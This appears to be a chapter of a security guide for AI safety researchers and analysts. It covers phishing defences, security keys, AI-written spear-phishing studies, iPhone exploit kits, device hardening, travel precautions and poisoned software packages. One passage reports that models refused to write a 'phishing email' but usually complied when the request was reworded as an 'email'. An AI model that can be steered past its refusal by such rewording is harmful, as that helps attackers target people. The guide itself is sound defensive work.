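Google published the best-known measurements in 2019. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They looked at the extra checks that Google demands when a login seems suspicious. Security questions and similar checks stopped as few as 10 percent of the attempts that began with phishing. In May of that year Google's Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki summarised how often checks that rely on a device had blocked an attack:

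| Extra check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most to anyone TA419 might write to. Codes sent by text message failed to stop about a quarter of targeted attacks, and no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The figures for text messages and phone prompts are probably too favourable now, because attackers can rent kits that relay both.

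A later Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023), estimated that a second check cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall, and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Authenticator apps protected accounts better than text messages. These averages mostly describe bulk attacks, which are far more common than targeted ones such as an individually written invitation from a fake White House official. Codes are still worth turning on for anyone who can't use a security key, because they stop most criminals.

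The worked example in the previous section assumed that a security key prevents nine in ten account takeovers. A key stops a larger share of phishing attacks at the login page, but attackers have other ways into an account.

### What a security key doesn't stop

Many services let a user who has registered a key log in with a code instead. An attacker's page can exploit this by making the victim's browser look like an old one that doesn't support keys, so that the real site offers the code. Keys fully protect the account only when the user or the organisation's administrator has turned off weaker login methods such as codes.

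**Account recovery.** An attacker may skip the login page and claim to have lost the key. If the provider then sends a reset link to an old email address, that address is as important as the main account. If it sends a text message instead, the attacker can try to persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. In a small organisation, an attacker can phone the colleague who manages the accounts and ask for a reset.

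A security key protects the login, but malware on the computer can still steal the session cookie afterwards.

**Permissions granted on a genuine page.** Microsoft lets a user log in on a device that is awkward to type on, such as a television, by entering a short code on another device. Attackers request one of these codes and send it to a victim with a plausible story. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page and approves the attackers' session. A security key does not prevent this because the address is correct. The security company Securonix described a campaign in which the attackers then searched mailboxes and created inbox rules. Sometimes they registered a device of their own within minutes.

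Connected apps carry a similar risk. A scheduling or note-taking app may ask for permission to read all of a user's email, and it can keep that permission after the user changes the password. An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring an administrator to approve each new app.

### Trials of AI-written spear phishing

TA419 wrote to only a few people. Several groups of researchers have tested whether AI would let an attacker tailor messages to far more people.

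Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants at random into four groups and counted who clicked a link:

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
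| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person making corrections | 56% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The resulting profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. The paper includes part of a profile of one of its authors, which described the author as deeply interested in AI safety and alignment. An email based on such a profile praised the author's recent paper and offered a collaboration on "AI threat modeling", with a link to apply and a deadline. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but usually complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

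With about 25 people in each group, each percentage could be off by around 20 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that tailored emails beat ordinary ones, but it can't show that AI equals human experts. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message. Participants were expecting emails from a study, which may have made them more likely to click. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, so the click rate among people who read their email may have been higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the same click rates.

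The more important result is that each automated email cost about four cents, while doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per target. At those rates, sending a tailored email to each of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff of AI safety organisations would take one person over 600 hours by hand, or cost about $44 if automated.

In a much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 people (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). They were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The researchers started with only email addresses and searched for them online to find each person's work and interests. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, reported that the personalised emails nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about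 three cents each. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 trial because of its size, and because the attack needed only an email address, which researchers often have on a public staff page.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a university trial in which 603 people at the business college received AI-written phishing emails. Of these, 17 percent clicked a link and 6 percent entered data. If ten colleagues each had those odds independently, there would be about an 84 percent chance that at least one would click and about a 47 percent chance that at least one would enter data. Because one mistake is enough for an attacker, a small group can't rely on everyone being careful.

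Personal details can make a phishing email more convincing, but they can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds of saying "open the link" by 28 percent, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. But participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the message came through an unsuitable channel. They knew that every email was fake, so their answers show what makes a message convincing, but can't predict how many people would click at work.

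AI can also help detect these emails. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often such a filter would block real mail. An opening message like TA419's would also be hard for a filter to catch, because it differs from a real invitation only in who sent it. The institute behind the Braunschweig trial advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, to limit the damage in advance, and to include personalised attacks in staff training (BIFOLD, 2026).

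### Which accounts to secure first

The main email account is the first to secure because it can usually reset the others. Next are the password manager and the Apple or Google account that holds passkeys and phone backups. The account with the phone company follows, since whoever controls the phone number receives its text messages. After these come work files and chat, then any account with access to unreleased models or code, and finally social media. A personal email account belongs near the top even if its owner never uses it for work, because attackers such as SweetSpecter have targeted personal addresses.

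For the most important accounts, the setup takes an afternoon:

1. Buy two security keys, at roughly $30 each for a basic model. Register both with every account on the list that accepts them. Carry one and leave the other at home or with someone trustworthy, so that losing a bag doesn't mean losing the account.
2. Print the recovery codes, which are single-use passwords for getting back in without a key. Store them on paper with the spare key. A copy in the email account is useless to a locked-out owner and very useful to an intruder.
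3. Turn off text messages and other codes as ways to log in or recover the account, but only after testing both keys. Remove old recovery addresses and phone numbers.
4. Review connected apps and forwarding rules, and delete any that nobody needs.

Google offers a free Advanced Protection Program for people at higher risk. It requires a security key or passkey, limits which outside apps can read the user's data, and makes account recovery slower and stricter. Slower recovery is a real drawback for someone who often loses things, but the program seems worth it for most policy analysts and evaluators.

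On services that don't accept keys, an app that generates codes is better than text messages, because an attacker can't get the codes by taking over the phone number. Neither stops a relay attack, so the user should open the site from a bookmark and never log in through a link.

### Checking an unexpected invitation, call or video

Proofpoint advises likely targets to treat unexpected messages about their field as a possible first step in an attack, and to verify them through a separate channel. Doing this for every email would take up most of a policy expert's time. TA419's first messages were harmless in themselves, so a sensible compromise is to reply freely but verify the sender before opening a link or file, logging in anywhere or sharing anything private.

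Anyone checking who sent a message has to use contact details that the message didn't supply. Someone who receives an email in Lynne Parker's name could find her through her own website or a mutual acquaintance and ask whether she wrote it. Someone invited to join a committee could phone the body that supposedly runs it, using the number on its official site. Replying to the email doesn't verify the sender, even if the address is familiar, because attackers also write from accounts they have taken over. Microsoft found that the phishing email in one attack on energy companies came from a trusted organisation's address.

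Instead of opening the sender's link, it often helps for the recipient to ask for the questions to be pasted into the email, or to offer to set up the shared document. A genuine colleague will rarely mind, but an attacker who needs the recipient to log in on a particular page will usually press for the original link.

Criminals increasingly use brands such as ChatGPT and Claude as bait, according to Microsoft (2026). Users have little need to investigate an alarming notice about an account, because they can ignore the link and open the service from a bookmark, where any real problem will be visible.

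Voices and faces are no longer good proof of identity. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Looking for odd lighting or stiff lips is a poor defence because the imitations keep improving. Hanging up and calling back on an already saved number is safer. Close colleagues can also agree on a code word in person, to use when someone asks for money, access or a password reset. If a journalist or recruiter calls and the recipient has no saved number for them, the recipient can call them back through their employer's switchboard before continuing the conversation.

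### The first hour after a mistake

The right response depends on what happened. Somebody who only replied to a fake invitation has lost very little. Somebody who opened a link but typed and downloaded nothing is probably safe with an up-to-date browser, but should report it anyway, since colleagues may have the same email. Somebody who entered a password or code, or approved a login, should act as if the attacker is already reading their mail:

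1. **Phone whoever manages the organisation's accounts.** An administrator can cut off every session at once. Email and work chat are bad choices for this call because the attacker may see them.
2. **Change the password and sign out of all sessions**, from a different device if possible. Type the real address or use a bookmark. Changing the password alone isn't enough, as Microsoft warns, because a stolen session cookie can go on working.
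3. **Remove whatever the attacker may have added.** Look for new forwarding rules, connected apps, registered devices, login methods and recovery addresses. A hidden rule can keep sending out copies of email long after the owner thinks the problem is over.
4. **Check the accounts that this one can reset**, starting with the password manager and cloud storage. Change any password that was the same as the stolen one.
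5. **Save the evidence.** Keep the original message, and write down what happened and when. An investigator will need the times to work out what the attacker saw.

A user who has opened a suspicious attachment should first disconnect the computer from the internet but leave it switched on. They should then change passwords and take any other steps from another device, because malware on the computer could record the new passwords.

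The next step is to notify the people whose information was in the account. The person the attacker impersonated can warn others once they know, and an evaluator may have a contractual duty to tell the AI company. An analyst whose mailbox contains the name of a confidential source should phone that source within the hour, without waiting to find out whether anyone has read the message.

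## Securing phones, laptops and other connected devices

Anyone who controls a logged-in phone can read its owner's email without a security key. Taking over an iPhone remotely used to be something governments did to a few chosen people, but in 2026 criminals were doing it through online ads.

### How an attacker gets into a device

Many attacks, including SweetSpecter's zip file, work only if the victim taps a link, opens a file or installs an app. A zero-click attack exploits a flaw in code that handles messages or calls in the background, so being careful about links, files and apps does not prevent it. In mid-2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky revealed that attackers had compromised the iPhones of dozens of its senior employees with a zero-click attack through iMessage, according to SecurityWeek.

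Malicious ads fall between the two. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that ran when an ad loaded while the user was only scrolling through Instagram. Parker's employer, iVerify, sells phone security, so it benefits from alarming stories, but other companies have documented similar campaigns.

A hostile network is less dangerous than its reputation suggests. Whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can usually see which sites a visitor opens, but can't read or change the pages if the connection is encrypted, as it is on nearly all major sites. Unencrypted pages are still a risk. In 2023, someone used an Egyptian phone network to redirect the politician Ahmed Eltantawy's browser to spyware when he opened unencrypted pages. Browsers can warn users before loading these pages, and the setting takes a minute to turn on.

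Finally, an attacker may get hold of the device itself. A thief who has watched someone type a passcode can open almost everything on the phone. Police and border officers can buy tools that guess passcodes or exploit flaws in the lock. Someone left alone with an unlocked laptop for five minutes can install malicious software on it.

### Coruna, a toolkit that changed hands

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, which its developers had combined into five complete chains. Together they covered every version of Apple's iOS from 13.0, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. An attack went like this:

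1. The victim opens a web page, and a hidden frame inside it loads Coruna. The code checks whether it is running on a real iPhone, and which model and iOS version it has. It quits if Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest security setting, is on, or if the victim is browsing privately.
2. Coruna picks the exploit that fits that version. The exploit uses a flaw in WebKit, the software that displays web pages in Safari, to run the attacker's code inside the browser.
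3. Further exploits break out of the restricted space in which iOS keeps the browser, then take over the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The attacker's program starts running with nearly unlimited access. The version Google analysed searched images for QR codes and notes for words such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and stole from cryptocurrency apps. It could also download extra modules.

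Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many compromised Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, and attacked only certain iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites and were attacking any vulnerable iPhone that visited. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that these sites hit more than 42,000 devices.

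The kit probably began as an American government tool. Two former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of it, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). A former Trenchant executive pleaded guilty to selling exploits and was sentenced to seven years in February 2026. Smalley links Coruna to those sales, though Google said in March that it didn't know how the kit had spread. In the attacker classes described in the threat-model section, RAND assumes that such tools stay with the people who can afford to build them. But Coruna, which iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole estimates cost millions of dollars to develop, was eventually used to steal from people who had clicked on a fake crypto exchange.

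A regular software update was enough to stop Coruna, however. iOS 17.3, released on 22 January 2024, fixed the last of the browser vulnerabilities the kit is known to have used. Google first saw the kit in use more than a year later, so all the victims in its account either had put off updating for a long time or had a phone too old for the new version.

Owners of older phones waited longer for fixes. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7* (2026) lists four Coruna-related fixes for the iPhone 6s, the iPhone 7 and the first iPhone SE. Apple released them on 11 March 2026, eight days after Google's report, although newer phones had received all four by January 2024. The iPhone 8 and iPhone X also lacked one of these fixes until that day, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.7.15 and iPadOS 16.7.15* (2026). TidBITS's *Older iPhones and iPads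 Receive Critical Security Updates for Coruna Exploits* (2026) took the delay as evidence that Apple doesn't bring every security fix to older versions. A phone can therefore be listed as up to date and still have flaws that Apple fixed in newer versions years ago.

### How far phone spyware has spread

*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), a report on a criminal advertising operation, describes a newer kit called DarkSword that works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. The kit chains six flaws, three of them zero-days, and Apple had fixed all six by iOS 26.3. Between May and November 2026, the operation used more than 480 web domains for its ads and targeted over 47 countries. Its software checked each visitor's iOS version and chose a matching kit. Leaked source code included a branch for phones with the DarkSword fixes and mentioned a file for iOS 26.3. That file was missing, so the leak shows that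 the criminals aimed to break into that version but doesn't prove that they could.

Avoiding disreputable websites offers little protection, because attackers can tamper with code that reputable sites load from other companies. On 16 November an attacker altered scripts from Optimizely, a service that many companies use to test changes to their web pages. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) reported that visitors to sites run by at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom, received the malicious code. The code was set up to load an iPhone exploit kit, though investigators reported no takeovers. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes the same method being used by hackers linked to APT29, a Russian espionage group.

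The best available infection rate comes from iVerify, which found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers and 0.7 per 1,000 at companies. About three quarters of the infections were Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest were spyware that companies sell to governments, such as Pegasus. These rates don't measure an individual's risk, because people who scan their phones aren't typical and may scan more than once. The lower rate at companies, many of which force their staff to update, is consistent with what Google found about Coruna.

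On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable iOS version to update before they could keep using the app. Until then, it will log out anyone whose phone shows signs of compromise, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

### Which defences to set up first

**Updates** come first because they would have stopped Coruna completely and take a few minutes a month. Automatic updates can lag by days or weeks, so checking by hand is worthwhile when a serious flaw is in the news. The 27.2 series, current at the time of writing, fixed 286 flaws across iPhones and Macs, according to SecurityWeek. Updates can't stop a zero-day, such as the three in DarkSword.

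A phone or laptop that no longer gets full updates needs replacing, and this is the one large expense everyone should accept. A cheap recent model is safer than an old flagship. Android makers vary widely in how many years of updates they promise, so buyers should check. Windows 10 lost regular support in October 2025.

**Restarting** a phone once a week takes little effort and removes spyware that runs only in memory, as much phone spyware does. The attacker still keeps any data already copied and can infect the phone again. A restart also makes a stolen phone harder to break into, because the keys to most of its files aren't available until someone enters the passcode. Recent iPhones and many Android phones restart by themselves after about three days without being unlocked.

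**Disk encryption** scrambles the files on a device so that a thief can't read them without the passcode or password. Phones have it by default. Mac owners may need to turn on FileVault, and Windows owners may need to turn on BitLocker or "device encryption". Either takes a few minutes, plus some waiting. Windows usually keeps a recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account, which helps if the owner forgets the password but also means that Microsoft can supply the key to a court. Encryption protects less if the passcode is easy to guess, so six random digits are the minimum, and a longer password with letters is better for anyone worried about attackers more capable than an ordinary thief. Encryption doesn't protect against malware, because the files are readable while the owner is using them.

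Having **fewer apps** means fewer flaws and fewer companies with access to contacts, photos and location. An hour is enough to delete apps and browser extensions that have gone unused for months and to withdraw permissions from the rest. An ad blocker is still worth installing because it stops many malicious ads before they load. It won't catch all of them, since some of the sites in the Optimizely attack delivered the script from their own web address, and most blockers can't block ads inside apps.

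**Backups** protect against losing files to theft, breakage or ransomware, but not against a thief publishing them. A $70 external drive is enough if the owner encrypts it and unplugs it after each copy, because malware can also scramble a connected drive. A second copy in another building protects against fire and burglary. Restoring a few files every three months checks that the backup works, since many people discover that theirs is empty only when they need it. In the invented risk table, the blogger loses an average of five working days a year to lost devices that held the only copy of some work. A backup that prevents nine tenths of that loss saves four and a half days for about three hours' work.

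**Lockdown Mode** is Apple's setting for people at risk of targeted spyware. It blocks most message attachments, link previews and FaceTime calls from strangers, turns off some browser features that attackers exploit, and stops accessories from connecting while the phone is locked. It takes five minutes to turn on. While it is on, some websites load slowly or look broken, and shared photo albums disappear. The user can exempt a website but is then less protected on that site.

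Lockdown Mode has a very good record. According to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, an Apple spokesperson said the company knew of no successful attack by mercenary spyware (the kind companies sell to governments) on a device in Lockdown Mode, and the head of Amnesty International's security lab said the same about the cases his team had seen. But they can only count attacks that somebody has found, and few people use the mode. Coruna's behaviour is better evidence, because its developers evidently thought iPhones in Lockdown Mode weren't worth attacking. They also made the kit avoid private browsing, but that isn't a security feature, and a later attacker could remove the check for it.

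Android's nearest equivalent is Advanced Protection, a device setting introduced with Android 16 in 2025. Google's separate programme for protecting accounts has almost the same name. The device setting blocks apps from outside the official store, limits risky browser features, prevents connections to old 2G networks and restarts a phone that has been locked for three days. It is less disruptive than Lockdown Mode for most people, but has a shorter track record.

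**A separate device** for sensitive work limits the damage if another device is compromised. If an evaluator reads news and joins video calls on one laptop but opens unreleased results only on another, a malicious ad on the first can't reach the results. A second device costs $400 or more, and carrying and updating two machines is a daily nuisance. The protection fails as soon as the owner emails a file from one to the other for convenience, so this approach suits only people with a small, well-defined set of secrets.

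### What to do about an Apple spyware alert

Apple warns people when it believes that mercenary spyware has targeted them individually. In autumn 2026, it sent warnings to people in 99 countries, according to *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026). One recipient, a journalist in Turkey, had received three such warnings that year. A researcher who examined several cases had so far found no sign of compromise in the logs. An alert therefore means that someone probably tried to get into the device, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded.

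Phishers can imitate these alerts. SC Media's *Apple warns users of mercenary spyware attacks on iPhones* (2026) says a real alert also appears when the user logs in at account.apple.com, and Apple never asks users to share a password or code, open a link or install anything. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* advises recipients to turn on Lockdown Mode, as does Apple, which also tells them to consult an expert. The digital rights group Access Now runs a free helpline for journalists, activists and other members of civil society, and an AI safety nonprofit could reasonably ask it for help.

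No alert doesn't mean no infection. According to iVerify, owners of phones with Coruna or DarkSword infections received no warning from Apple.

### Microphones, cameras and location

Spyware such as Pegasus can switch on a phone's microphone and camera, and Smalley reports that Coruna and DarkSword give an attacker enough control to do the same. But most of the infections iVerify found were used to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and no public case shows anyone using a phone to listen to a meeting about AI safety. The one documented attempt to bug an AI company was at OpenAI, and the prosecution says it involved a recorder behind a television.

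Other listening methods have worked only in laboratories or have not yet appeared in a real attack on ordinary people. Researchers have recovered speech from a phone's motion sensor and from the vibrations of a light bulb, but a spy close enough to try these methods would probably find it easier to hide a recorder. Some forum writers also worry that sensor data could help someone manipulate the phone's owner, but that is a separate claim with weaker support.

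A microphone that a participant turned on deliberately is by far the most likely to cause trouble in a meeting. AI note-taking apps join calls, transcribe everything and store the transcript with a supplier. Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts inside Anthropic's business tools without planting listening devices. Asking at the start of a meeting whether anything is recording takes five seconds and prevents more leaks than camera covers do.

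A laptop camera cover costs a dollar or two and is worth having, mainly for a machine that sits open in a bedroom. It protects against embarrassment and blackmail but doesn't block the microphone, so it does little to protect secrets. It should be thin, or a sticker, because a thick one can crack the screen when the lid closes.

Leaving phones outside the room makes sense when a conversation includes something that would seriously hurt someone if it got out, such as the name of a whistleblower or a working method for removing a model's safeguards. In those cases, watches, earbuds and laptops should stay outside too. For an ordinary staff meeting, the practice wastes time and makes people feel silly, and they soon stop doing it. Putting phones in another room with the door shut is better than switching them off and keeping them in a bag, since malware could fake the shutdown, but none of these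 precautions would have found the recorder at OpenAI.

Location tracking is more common than eavesdropping. Many free apps collect location data and sell it to data brokers, whose customers have included government agencies. A person can deny location access to every app that doesn't need it, allow weather apps only an approximate location, and turn off location history in their Google account. These changes take about 15 minutes. The phone company still knows roughly where the phone is, so an analyst who doesn't want a record of visiting a source has to leave the phone at home. Even that reveals something if the analyst doesn't normally leave it there overnight.

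Smart speakers, televisions and doorbells are designed to listen or watch, and they send some of what they record to the manufacturer. They sometimes start recording by mistake. Many cheap ones also stop getting updates within a few years. People who discuss confidential work at home should unplug the speaker in that room or use its mute switch, and put their other smart devices on the router's guest network so that a compromised light bulb can't reach the laptop. Replacing the whole smart home system would take days and isn't worth it for most researchers.

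### Where encrypted messages leak

In an end-to-end encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp, the sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipients' devices can read it. The company that carries the message can't read its text or hand it over. Slack, ordinary email and text messages lack this protection. End-to-end encryption protects messages only in transit, though, and they usually leak at the sender's or a recipient's end.

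**Linked devices.** Messaging apps such as Signal let users read their chats on a laptop after scanning a QR code with their phone. An attacker can disguise this code as a group invitation, so that a victim who scans it links the attacker's computer to their own account. In February 2025, Google reported that Russia-aligned hackers had done this to Signal users of interest to Russian intelligence. Users can check the list of linked devices in the app's settings in under a minute.

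**Backups.** WhatsApp's cloud backups are end-to-end encrypted only if the user turns that option on. Apple can normally read an iCloud backup, including the messages in it, unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection. With either option on, the company can't recover the backup for a user who loses the recovery key. Each option also protects only the user's own backup, and the other person in a conversation may have the same messages in an unprotected one.

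**Notifications** can show a message's text on a locked screen, and some apps pass message details through Apple's or Google's servers. Signal uses those servers only to wake the app so it can check for messages. It can also hide the sender's name and the text from the screen, but users then have to open the app to see who wrote.

People's mistakes can expose messages even when the encryption works. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. Small groups should check the member list before discussing anything sensitive. Setting messages to delete after a few weeks limits what a stolen phone can reveal, but organisations should not do this for records they have a legal duty to keep.

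### Crossing borders and working abroad

American border officers can search a traveller's phone without a warrant, though they do so for only roughly one in ten thousand arriving travellers. A US citizen who refuses to unlock a phone can still enter the country, but the officers may keep the device for days or longer and try to open it themselves. A foreign visitor who refuses risks being turned away. In the UK, it is a crime to refuse to give a passcode to officers using counter-terrorism powers at a port.

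The best preparation for a border search is to carry less data. Officers can't find a file that isn't on the laptop, and since 2018 US policy has limited them to examining what is stored on the device itself, not remote storage. Before the trip, an evaluator can move sensitive files to the organisation's server, log out of work accounts and delete the apps, then reinstall them on arrival. This takes an hour or two each way. A completely empty phone may attract questions, so it is better to carry an ordinary one with little sensitive data on it.

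Travellers should switch devices off before reaching the checkpoint. The files then require the passcode, and no one can open the phone with its owner's face or fingerprint. Courts have protected these less consistently than passcodes. Lying to an officer or wiping a phone during an inspection can itself be a crime. Anyone who isn't a citizen, or whose phone contains a confidential source's name, should talk to a lawyer before travelling.

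For trips to a country whose intelligence service has an obvious interest in AI, companies usually lend staff a laptop and phone with only the files for that trip, and wipe both afterwards. A hotel safe won't stop hotel staff or the police, so a device that has been out of its owner's sight is no more trustworthy than a borrowed one. Warnings about attacks through public USB charging points are much more common than known attacks, and travellers can avoid the risk by charging with their own plug.

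### Advice from inside the community and from officials

People in AI safety have written security advice for one another, and it differs from official advice mostly because it assumes different adversaries. In 2025, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind published two privacy guides in a personal capacity. The researcher was mainly worried about surveillance by the US government. The more advanced guide suggests replacing the phone's software with GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones. It estimates that this takes about $550 and six hours. It also recommends switching from Windows to Linux (an estimated 20 hours), buying a router with open-source software, and sending all traffic through a VPN, a service that hides the sites someone visits from their internet provider. The guide says these steps won't protect anyone from an investigation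 aimed at them personally.

In an April 2026 forum post, a programmer guessed that a model like Claude Mythos could find serious flaws in more than 1 percent of the programs on their computer, and expected such models to reach ordinary criminals within a year or two. The programmer trusted big software makers to fix their own flaws, but not small ones. So they recommended hiding home servers from the open internet, using security keys for email and the password manager, keeping good backups, setting alerts on bank accounts and running risky programs in sandboxes.

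The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote guidance for "highly targeted" people, such as senior officials, in December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies. CISA advises them to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, replace text-message codes with security keys, use recent phones with up-to-date software, and turn on Lockdown Mode if they have an iPhone.

CISA tells people not to use a personal VPN because it only moves their trust from the internet provider to the VPN company, while the privacy guides treat one as essential. Both can be right for their own readers. A VPN hides browsing from an internet provider that might share it with the government, but it wouldn't have stopped Coruna or TA419's fake login page, and a badly run VPN company can see a great deal. Policy analysts whose main worry is foreign spies can skip the VPN.

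The second disagreement is about Lockdown Mode, which the guide says most readers probably shouldn't turn on because it is inconvenient. That was a fair judgement in October 2025, when iPhone exploit kits seemed to threaten only a few targets, but it now looks too relaxed for anyone with confidential sources or access to unreleased models. Trying the mode for a week takes little effort, and it is easy to turn off.

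The 2026 campaigns mostly support the forum post's trust in large manufacturers, since Apple had fixed Coruna's flaws long before criminals used them on a large scale. The post's emphasis on small programs suits programmers, who install many of them. For someone who mainly uses email and a browser, the 20 hours it takes to move to Linux would be better spent on updates, backups and account security.

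### Three setups

The times and prices below are rough estimates. They leave out security keys and the price of replacing a phone or laptop that no longer gets updates. Each setup includes everything in the rows above it.

| Setup | What to do | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | Turn on automatic updates and disk encryption; set a six-digit or longer passcode; restart weekly; delete unused apps; install an ad blocker; use Signal for private conversations; keep an offline backup | 3 hours, then 20 minutes a month | $70 for a drive |
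| **Raised** | Turn on Lockdown Mode or Android's Advanced Protection; use a long password on the phone; encrypt cloud backups; hide message previews; check linked devices monthly; keep a second backup elsewhere; clear out devices before travelling | 4 more hours, then 1 hour a month | $70 more |
| **High-risk** | Keep a separate phone and laptop for sensitive work; borrow devices for risky trips; hold the most sensitive conversations away from all electronics; arrange expert help in advance | 15 more hours, then 3 hours a month | $1,000 to $2,000 more |

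The blogger from the earlier example needs only the basic setup and is better off spending any remaining time keeping their home address private. The policy analyst should choose the raised setup because of the officials' names. The outside evaluator needs the raised setup for everyday work and the high-risk setup during the three weeks with an unreleased model. The AI company may be willing to lend the laptop for those weeks. Anyone who has received a genuine Apple alert should move to the high-risk setup at least until an expert has examined the phone.

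## Running research software and AI agents safely

A fully updated laptop will still run whatever its owner installs, and machine-learning researchers install a lot of software. A typical project uses dozens of packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. Anyone can publish a package in a public repository such as PyPI, the main one for the programming language Python. Each package can also install others that the researcher has never heard of. Many projects also load model files made by strangers.

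A researcher's laptop usually holds access keys, the long passwords that programs use to rent cloud computers or query AI models. Most of these keys work without a second login check, so a thief who copies one can use it immediately. Researchers also increasingly run AI agents, often with permission to read every file and run every command that the researchers themselves can.

### How a poisoned package stole credentials

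LiteLLM is a Python package that lets one program use models from many AI companies. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. In March 2026, attackers got hold of a key for publishing new versions, after a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. On 24 March they used it:

- **10:39 UTC.** The attackers published version 1.82.7, with malware in a part of the package that runs only when a program loads it.
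- **10:52.** They published version 1.82.8, which was worse. Installing it was enough to set off the malware, as Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explained.
- **10:58.** The code editor on Callum McMahon's laptop fetched the new version. McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, hadn't asked for LiteLLM. The editor had started a small tool that depended on it, according to *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (McMahon, 2026).

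The laptop froze and crashed because a bug in the malware made it start new processes endlessly, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) describes. McMahon, who isn't a security researcher, investigated with Claude Code, confirmed the malware in an isolated environment and alerted PyPI.

PyPI says it blocked the poisoned versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. FutureSearch had earlier counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, but PyPI runs the repository and its later figures are probably better. One automated system can download a package hundreds of times, so neither number is a count of victims.

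The malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and passwords for server clusters, then sent them to the attackers. PyPI warned that attackers can use stolen credentials like these to add malware to another package. The same Trivy compromise led to malware in a second package, telnyx, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Most of the victims' exposure came from installing the newest version of LiteLLM by default. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs did this. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which would have allowed a poisoned version. A bug in the attackers' code helped end the attack early. Without it, the attack might have lasted days.

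### Model files that run code

A model file should be a large table of numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. The best known is pickle, which Python uses to save almost any object. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. These steps can fetch a function from elsewhere on the computer and run it with inputs from the file. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs any system command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model that deletes all the files on the computer as it loads.

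The safetensors format avoids this because it stores only numbers and simple labels, with no instructions to run. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also stores only data.

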